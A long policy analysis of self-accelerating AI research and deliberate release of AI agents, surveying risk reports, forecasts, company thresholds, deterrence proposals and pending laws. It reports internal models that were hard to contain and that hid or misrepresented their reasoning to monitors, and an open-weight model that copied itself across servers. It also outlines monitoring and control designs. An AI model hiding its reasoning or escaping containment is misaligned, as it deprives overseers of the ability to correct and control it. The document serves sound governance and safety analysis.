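One safeguard is the company's own judgement of how fast its research is moving. Anthropic publishes this in periodic risk reports, which METR doubted from the start. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded to show much about risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

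The next report, published on 14 August, understated the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR could also read the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. From one leading indicator in that version, METR calculated 1.97. As Brinsa recounts, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version would have concluded that the company was well below the twofold threshold, when it was almost at it. Anthropic's wording was still defensible, since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

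In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later and five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. If the pace of progress doubled, a model generation that used to last six months would last three, so this delay would be longer than a generation.

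Tests can also fall behind. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with less confidence, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated. When models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer distinguish a small advance from a large one. Developers can write harder tests, but that takes time, and the need for them grows as models improve faster.

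The same report disclosed that a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, had gone unnoticed for 11 months. Faster research did not obviously cause this, but it makes such a delay matter more, because 11 months at the doubled pace bring as much progress as 22 did before. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for disclosing its lapses and says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. Other companies may look safer simply because they publish less.

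Human review is the safeguard under the most direct pressure. The Next Web reports that reviewing code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic when Claude wrote 80 per cent of it. An engineer who spent one hour a day reading code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much with the same care. The company can keep this safeguard intact only by accepting slower research. Otherwise it has to read less carefully or let AI do most of the reading.

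OpenAI, for its part, extended its monitoring to all training runs of its strongest models only after outside testers had found gaps.

It would help to know how much of the gain from AI the companies devote to safety. Anthropic proposes to publish how it divides its computing power, among other measures, and METR had planned to check how much went to safety and how much to capabilities. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The company says it will let independent evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside the company. Until they do, nobody outside can tell whether safety research is getting its share of the acceleration.

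### No such figures for deliberate release

Nobody has comparable data on deliberate release. METR could interview Anthropic's researchers because they all work in one place and keep records, but people who might release an agent have no common employer and have good reasons to stay quiet. Download counts for open-weight models don't show how many people use them, because one download can serve a whole company and one automated system can download the same model hundreds of times.

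The research data bear indirectly on deliberate release. If open-weight models stay about six months behind while the best closed models improve twice as fast, the agents that anyone can release will also improve twice as fast. The defenders' six-month lead would then equal a full year of progress at the old pace. But METR's estimate for all developers together is lower, so the others may not be keeping up with Anthropic. If they are not, the six-month lag will grow.

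## What surveys and forecasts add

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, a small group of AI forecasters, brought its forecasts sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. The term means, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had previously given it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

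They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### How the 2027 forecast works

Several of their methods simply extend a recent trend. "Research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, reaches the superhuman level in July or September 2027 if it keeps improving at its recent pace. The estimate is late 2027 based on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI systems do, and mid-2028 based on the speed-ups that staff report.

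Lifland and colleagues also ran a more detailed growth model under many different assumptions. They kept only the runs in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, which is how they read METR's estimate. The median date in those runs is February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

Most of these methods start from Anthropic's data or METR's assessment of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. At the low end of METR's range, AI would account for an acceleration of about 1.2 times, no more than the second version of the model requires for May.

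The growth model also has a poor recent record. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues have discarded the runs that don't fit, so they now rely on a small and unusual set of assumptions. They suggest reasons why the model was wrong but reach no firm conclusion, and say they published quickly because the subject was urgent.

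Their forecast gives a date for automated research but no probability of losing control. They also believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. The date could be right even if these beliefs are wrong.

The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

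### When the wording changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys AI researchers, asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. When researchers were asked the same question about every occupation, their combined forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116.

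A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions. The later date is also unstable, since it was 2164 in the survey a year earlier.

The newer forecasts use still other milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April, forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A company could reach that point while people still chose all the experiments.

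| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
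| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

For self-accelerating research, the superhuman AI researcher is the most relevant milestone. The other milestones can come much earlier or later without changing how fast a company can build successors.

### What AI researchers think of an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about the intelligence explosion. They read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A small majority gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being right. The question didn't specify when AI systems would do that research. It also covered technology in general, so someone who expects AI to improve explosively but laboratory work to stay slow could reasonably rate the argument as unlikely.

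*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth, most often because of limited computing power. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many of those 15 expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

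Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers admitted that believers are more likely to join. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups therefore have social reasons to agree with their colleagues, so a poll of either group would be weak evidence.

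The figure of 20 out of 25 probably overstates concern among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who don't take the subject seriously rarely write papers about it or agree to spend an hour discussing it.

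The counts are also rough. Field and colleagues had Claude sort the transcripts into categories. According to their summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use, but in the detailed results only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer did.

In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). This preference is hard to convert into a probability, because a person could support a slowdown over a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe or a 50 per cent one.

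### What company staff say

Employees have seen models that outside forecasters have not. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

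Some staff think researchers can fix the problem, others want to keep future models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

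Anthropic's reply is right about self-accelerating research, which takes place inside the company anyway. Keeping a model internal could speed up that research. In Field and colleagues' interviews a year earlier, researchers expected companies to hold back their best models mainly to stay ahead of competitors and to save computing power for their own research. Keeping a model internal does little to prevent deliberate release either, since customers of a closed model never get its weights.

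Two dozen sources can't show what share of several thousand employees agree, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. But the concern doesn't seem limited to junior staff. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher saying in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is one person's impression, but a company could check it by surveying its staff anonymously.

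### Why deliberate release is hard to ask about

Surveys about losing control in general can't easily distinguish the two routes. DiMolfetta reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026) that dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the US Defense Department. An official who fears that a fanatic will deliberately release a downloaded model and one who fears a laboratory's self-accelerating research could give the same percentage, though they would want different precautions.

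Asking people whether they would release a dangerous agent themselves would hardly help, because the risk depends on a tiny fraction of people, and surveys measure tiny fractions least accurately. Suppose one person in 10,000 would do it, and a pollster questions 10,000 people. On average, one of them should say yes, if that person is honest. But if 1 per cent of the others say yes because they misread the question or are joking, the pollster also gets about 100 false answers.

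A pollster could more easily ask whether AI should succeed humanity, but the answers would be weak evidence of how many people would act on that belief.

Forecasters, by contrast, need an event that somebody can confirm. A failed release may never become known, and a successful one might look like ordinary cybercrime for months. Forecasters could instead predict the conditions for a release, such as when an open-weight model will first copy itself to servers that nobody prepared for it. Those forecasts would help estimate how many people could release a capable agent and whether it would survive, but not how many people would want to release one.

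Forecasts of automated research also bear on deliberate release. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and open-weight models match it 3 to 12 months later, anyone could download such a model by the end of 2028. It would probably take longer, because the estimate of 3 to 12 months compares open-weight models with those the public can use, and companies have stronger ones they have not released.

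### The sceptics

The best-known sceptical case is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people had to build applications, reorganise their work and learn to trust the results. They expect AI to spread slowly for the same reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power, and argue that people can keep control of very capable systems with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system may do.

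This is a strong argument about the economy, but self-accelerating research doesn't depend on hospitals or banks adopting a new model. An AI company can use the model in its own research the same day. Slow adoption may also make deliberate release more dangerous, because it delays the defenders while the agent can use the newest model without anyone's approval.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in a joint statement with several of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that AI more capable than people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how likely such AI was to arrive soon.

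Some sceptics accept that AI will keep doing better on tests but doubt what the tests measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. He and Lifland could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, so high scores alone won't settle their dispute.

The second International AI Safety Report also records deep disagreement about loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, others think it likely, and others think it is fairly unlikely but would be harmful enough to deserve attention.

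### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates the first such solution to September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. An unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis soon afterwards.

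Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd himself was more optimistic than most, forecasting that AI systems would score 32 per cent on a difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

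The AI 2027 scenario erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent. The year in the scenario's title was the one they considered most likely, but their median dates were later. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, three of the scenario's authors pushed their dates back during 2025, and two brought them forward again in early 2026. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but such large swings suggest that the November dates could move again.

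An older expert survey had no consistent bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counted six milestones that AI reached earlier than the experts expected and six that it reached later. So the recent run of underestimates may not continue, and a forecaster who corrects for it could easily overcorrect.

Most of these scores concern tests, revenue and other measurable outcomes. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting loss of control, because it has not happened.

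Company leaders came closest in Todd's comparison and were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they expect within six months usually takes six to 18 months. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target Altman announced 29 months ahead. Applying Todd's rule to this longer period gives a range from March 2028 to early 2033.

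## Which rules and commitments address which route

In their March 2025 strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping the means of deliberate release away from terrorists and other rogue actors, because such actors are unpredictable. They propose deterring rival states from racing to automate AI research, because those states already have the means to do it but respond to threats.

### Keeping the means from rogue actors

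Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, and officials would visit datacenters to check that the chips were still there. A chip could estimate its own position by timing signals from known landmarks, and switch itself off in a country where it isn't allowed. Companies would guard their model weights against theft, and would detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

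Chips are hard to track. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Huang said he had been unaware of it.

Even perfect chip tracking would do little against a small release, because the open-weight model that copied itself across four machines in Palisade's tests needs only one rented processor. Chip controls are more useful against a group that wants to run thousands of agents or a state that wants a large research programme.

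### Deterring states by threatening sabotage

The deterrence proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is based on the threat a state faces when a rival is about to fully automate its AI research. The rival could lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and might then become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Both possibilities give the threatened state a reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

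Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because large datacenters are hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which response, build datacenters far from cities, and agree not to fortify them.

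Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to analyse whether to start self-improvement when another party faces the same decision. A simple example shows why the threat of sabotage could matter. Suppose each full-speed project has an independent 50 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. The first government to start adds 50 percentage points of risk. The second adds only 25, because half the time the first project has already led to loss of control. The second government therefore gains less safety by holding back, and it also falls behind. If it can sabotage the first project instead, it can avoid both the race and the risk.

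The main criticism is that deterrence needs a threshold that both sides can observe. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from its seismic waves, but AI research is automated gradually, inside buildings that look the same from above. There is also no obvious share of AI-led research at which a rival should strike. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal records, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably know less. A rival might therefore notice a runaway project too late, or attack a datacenter that was only running chatbots.

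Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can find out a good deal. At most AI companies, they write, a spy would need only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. The threat of sabotage also gives states leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might one day inspect a project's code and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model, without revealing trade secrets.

The reply shows that deterrence could work between governments that also accept inspections, but it is less convincing for governments that don't. Reading a company's messages may reveal its plans, but it doesn't show how close the research is to accelerating out of control, which the company's own staff may not know. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call the AI inspectors speculative.

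### Company thresholds for automated research

Companies have set their own capability thresholds, the points at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a lower and a higher threshold. The table lists OpenAI's thresholds from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

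| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress (a single threshold) | |
| OpenAI | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
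| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI's lower threshold requires stronger security. At the higher one, the company has promised to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. This is the firmest of these commitments, but one of the threshold's two triggers, a sustained fivefold increase in pace, could take effect late. At that pace, a six-month generation of models would last about five weeks, too short for the two-month safety check in the earlier example. OpenAI would wait several months to confirm that the pace had lasted, while two or more further generations arrived. The other trigger, a superhuman research scientist, could bring the halt sooner if the company recognised one in time.

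Google DeepMind has extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its research thresholds. This matters because self-accelerating research can begin long before a company releases anything.

Anthropic's threshold applies whether the company has observed the doubling or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A doubling still leaves some time to correct faults, so a threshold set there gives a more useful warning than one set at five times the pace.

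It is less clear how much difference the warning makes. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to argue in writing that the risks from misaligned models were acceptably low. Meeting the 2026 threshold does not seem to require a pause. Two weeks after the filing, the company still described a slowdown as something it might choose.

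Each company also decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and can change that threshold. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since one company stopping alone may not make the world safer, but it means that a careless company could lead a more careful one to weaken its commitments.

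### Slowing down together

A coordinated slowdown would address that problem. In June 2026, Anthropic called for preparations for one. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework for deliberately slowing development if risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). They wanted ways to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

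Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, do not expect such an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues were equally doubtful in 2025, partly because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a pause.

People also disagree about what to slow down. Almost every AI company uses AI to write code, so a ban on all AI assistance would stop ordinary work. The think tank IST is trying to distinguish routine development from true self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks which configurations of automated research need stronger safeguards. This is a sensible place to start, because the same model is less dangerous when it proposes experiments to a person than when it can change its successor's training unsupervised. But IST's staff acknowledge in *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* that there is "no consensus"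 on what oversight should look like.

Ginns and colleagues offer a detailed design:

- The AI researcher works in an isolated environment and can act only through a gateway, a piece of ordinary software that records each action and can stop it.
- People sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work runs at full speed, but a change to the next model's training or tests needs written justification and human approval.
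- One monitoring model checks every action. A second, from a different company, must approve everything that isn't routine, and reports to an outside panel.
- Any monitor can freeze the research, but only a person on the outside panel can restart it.
- A person must approve every successor model.

Approval of each successor would directly address the danger that a new generation starts work before anyone has examined the previous one. The second monitor also addresses the worry that a model would miss its own faults in a copy of itself. Ginns and colleagues tested the design on paper against five incidents based on behaviour researchers had seen in experiments, and found that it would have stopped three before they took effect.

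Human approval would still provide little protection if the approver no longer understood the research. Companies would also have to let a competitor's model monitor their most valuable research, which few would probably accept unless the law required it.

### Rules that could prevent deliberate release

The rules that matter most for deliberate release apply before a company publishes a model's weights. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried retraining them for harmful purposes, concentrating on biology and hacking. Testing whether a released agent could sustain itself would require different tasks, such as finding and paying for servers.

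A rule for American developers also leaves out much of the supply of open-weight models. California has little power over the Chinese company Zhipu, for example. Even if American companies stopped publishing weights, people who wanted to release an agent could still download Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Stricter American rules would therefore help mainly with models that are more capable than the Chinese ones.

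A company has more control over security against theft. It can restrict who may copy the weights and watch for unusually large transfers. These measures also protect against foreign spies, so companies have commercial reasons to adopt them.

Cloud companies could check who rents their processors. Such checks already hinder agents that try to obtain servers themselves, but they do less to stop a person who signs up under his own name and then hands the account to an agent. The provider could close the account once somebody reported the agent, but that would not remove copies of the agent at other companies.

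Liability would do little to deter someone who wants to end the world, but it could influence the company that publishes the model. If the company had to pay for harm, it would have a reason to test more carefully, and insurers would have a reason to check how it tests. This works better for moderate harm than for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage a catastrophe would cause.

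The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The word "unintended" fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face better than it fits a deliberate release, because an agent that copies itself on its user's orders is doing what the user intended. Unless the final bill specifies whose intention counts, a developer could argue that only the user is responsible.

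### Laws already in force

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk of loss of control, including from models that can improve themselves. They must also protect the weights of their most capable models against theft, but this duty ends when they publish the weights. The code requires an assessment before publication but offers little protection afterwards.

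The code is weaker on self-accelerating research, because the AI Act mainly concerns models that a company puts on the European market. It is doubtful at best that the Act covers a model that an American company uses only for its own research. The code has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers AI models that companies use internally. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. This makes SB 53 more relevant to automated research than many rules that apply only once a product launches.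 However, it mostly requires companies to describe and follow their own safeguards, and it doesn't limit how fast they may automate research.

SB 53 also requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights. But they have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, because otherwise it doesn't count as a "critical safety incident." This is a serious gap for deliberate release, because defenders would need to know about a stolen model before anyone used it.

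The federal government had no comparable law, and according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it opposed state efforts to regulate the most advanced AI. But it has stopped models through export controls. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with them. Export controls can work quickly, but they suit products that reach customers better than research that stays in one building.

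### What Congress might do

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four others introduced the original version on 23 July, and it included independent audits, incident reports and heavier duties for larger developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the seven weeks from discussion draft to bill as fast for Congress. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

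Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model. If that includes publishing weights, the Act would be the most direct American safeguard against deliberate release, because a regulator could refuse the licence before the model became impossible to recall. The Act would do less about a model that stays inside the company. Schiff seems aware of this limitation, since he praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

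The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had asked the Senate in September for examination at both stages. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act is the first of these bills to address self-improvement directly. Under it, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast a company's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

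*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its rules would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before most of the rules meant to control it would apply.

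Senator John Kennedy announced an AI kill switch bill in September. A company can build a switch for models on its own servers, which might help stop runaway research if someone noticed it in time, but that switch couldn't turn off a copy on someone else's computer. Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill or two competing ones to advance soon.

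Eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins.

Companies have also proposed legislation to Congress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a developer's blueprint under which CAISI would measure recursive self-improvement, and federal law would copy recent state laws and then override the states. Anthropic circulated a draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than under present law.

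### California's proposed speed limits

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced a more aggressive measure, SB 27. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms that would start in April 2027. One would cap the share of its computing power that a very large developer may spend on advanced AI research. The other would make the company wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. During that period, the company could still serve the model to customers, evaluate it, train it further, or use it for safety and security work.

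The waiting period restarts whenever the company changes the model's weights. Otherwise, a company could avoid long training runs, and the scrutiny that comes with them, by repeatedly improving one model. A two-month waiting period would leave time for the two-month safety check before each new model began work on its successor.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses it, but says he would not have done so a year earlier because he would have worried too much about poor or heavy-handed implementation. Congress could override the bill. The draft Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026), though nobody has formally introduced it.

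### The international call for control

Twenty-two leaders and ministers published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the President of Finland's website on 21 September 2026. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Australia and the president of the European Commission, but nobody from the United States or China. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and governments for shared incident reports. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

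The last request is the most relevant to self-accelerating research, because a company can cross a threshold before it deploys anything. The statement does not mention open weights or people who might deliberately release an agent. It is not binding, and other leaders can still sign it. In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre welcomed such calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, but wanted practical solutions.

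The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was more specific on 30 November, when he called recursive self-improvement a "dangerous tipping point" and urged nations to set a limit together (Woollacott, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, 2026). He proposed the principle that humans must always keep control over AI systems, but this doesn't give an inspector a criterion for stopping a research programme.

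| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Deliberate release | Self-accelerating research |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In force, voluntary | Risk assessment; protection of weights until publication | Risk assessment, but doubtful for models used only internally |
| SB 53 | In force | Companies describe how they protect weights | Reports on risks from internal use; no speed limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill, not passed | Audits; power to block dangerous models | Audits and incident reports; no binding standards |
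| MONITOR Act | Introduced, not passed | Licence before release | Little hold on models that stay internal |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests and power to block release; liability | Tests before internal use; possible limits on pace and automation |
| AI kill switch bill | Not passed | Can't reach copies on other people's machines | Could help stop a company's own systems |
| SB 27 | Introduced in California | Little direct effect | Cap on research computing; delay before new models do research |
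| Leaders' call | Non-binding, open for signature | Testing before deployment | Possible institution to verify thresholds |

### When keeping a model internal hides the research

Suppose a company finishes a model that is unusually good at both hacking and AI research. Publishing the weights would make deliberate release much easier. Keeping the model internal avoids that, but the company can spend months using it to build a successor, and outsiders may not know that either model exists.

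As a middle option, the company can let customers use the model on its servers. This gives almost no additional people the chance to leak the weights, and it lets outside researchers test the model. However, a customer could misuse the model until the company cuts off access, and competitors could train imitations on its answers. If the model has dangerous abilities, those risks may justify delaying customer access, but they don't justify keeping out inspectors.

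Inspection adds little to the risk of a leak. If a thousand employees can copy the weights and 20 inspectors get the same access, the number of people able to leak them rises by 2 per cent. Inspectors can also do most of their work on the company's machines, without permission to copy anything.

Research methods are harder to share safely, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more suspicious of that explanation and notes that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market launch. A company about to go public may want investors to know how fast it is progressing without revealing its methods to competitors. Readers can't tell from the redacted version whether the secrecy protects the public, the company or both.

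A government inspector could read the full evidence and publish only a conclusion, such as whether research had doubled in speed and whether safety checks still finished in time. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, which could be a start. But auditors whom a company chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it, and a government that wants to beat a rival state may not want to be told that its best company should slow down. Ginns and colleagues' outside panel would report to a government body, so it would have the second problem unless it could also publish its findings.

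SB 27's waiting period would reduce the conflict in another way, because a company could offer a new model to customers before using it to automate research. Outsiders would then have a chance to find faults before the model helped design its successor. The company could still keep the model from customers, but that would no longer give it a head start in research. It could use the model for safety work immediately, so somebody would have to decide what counts as safety work, since some safety research, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, also makes the model a better AI researcher.
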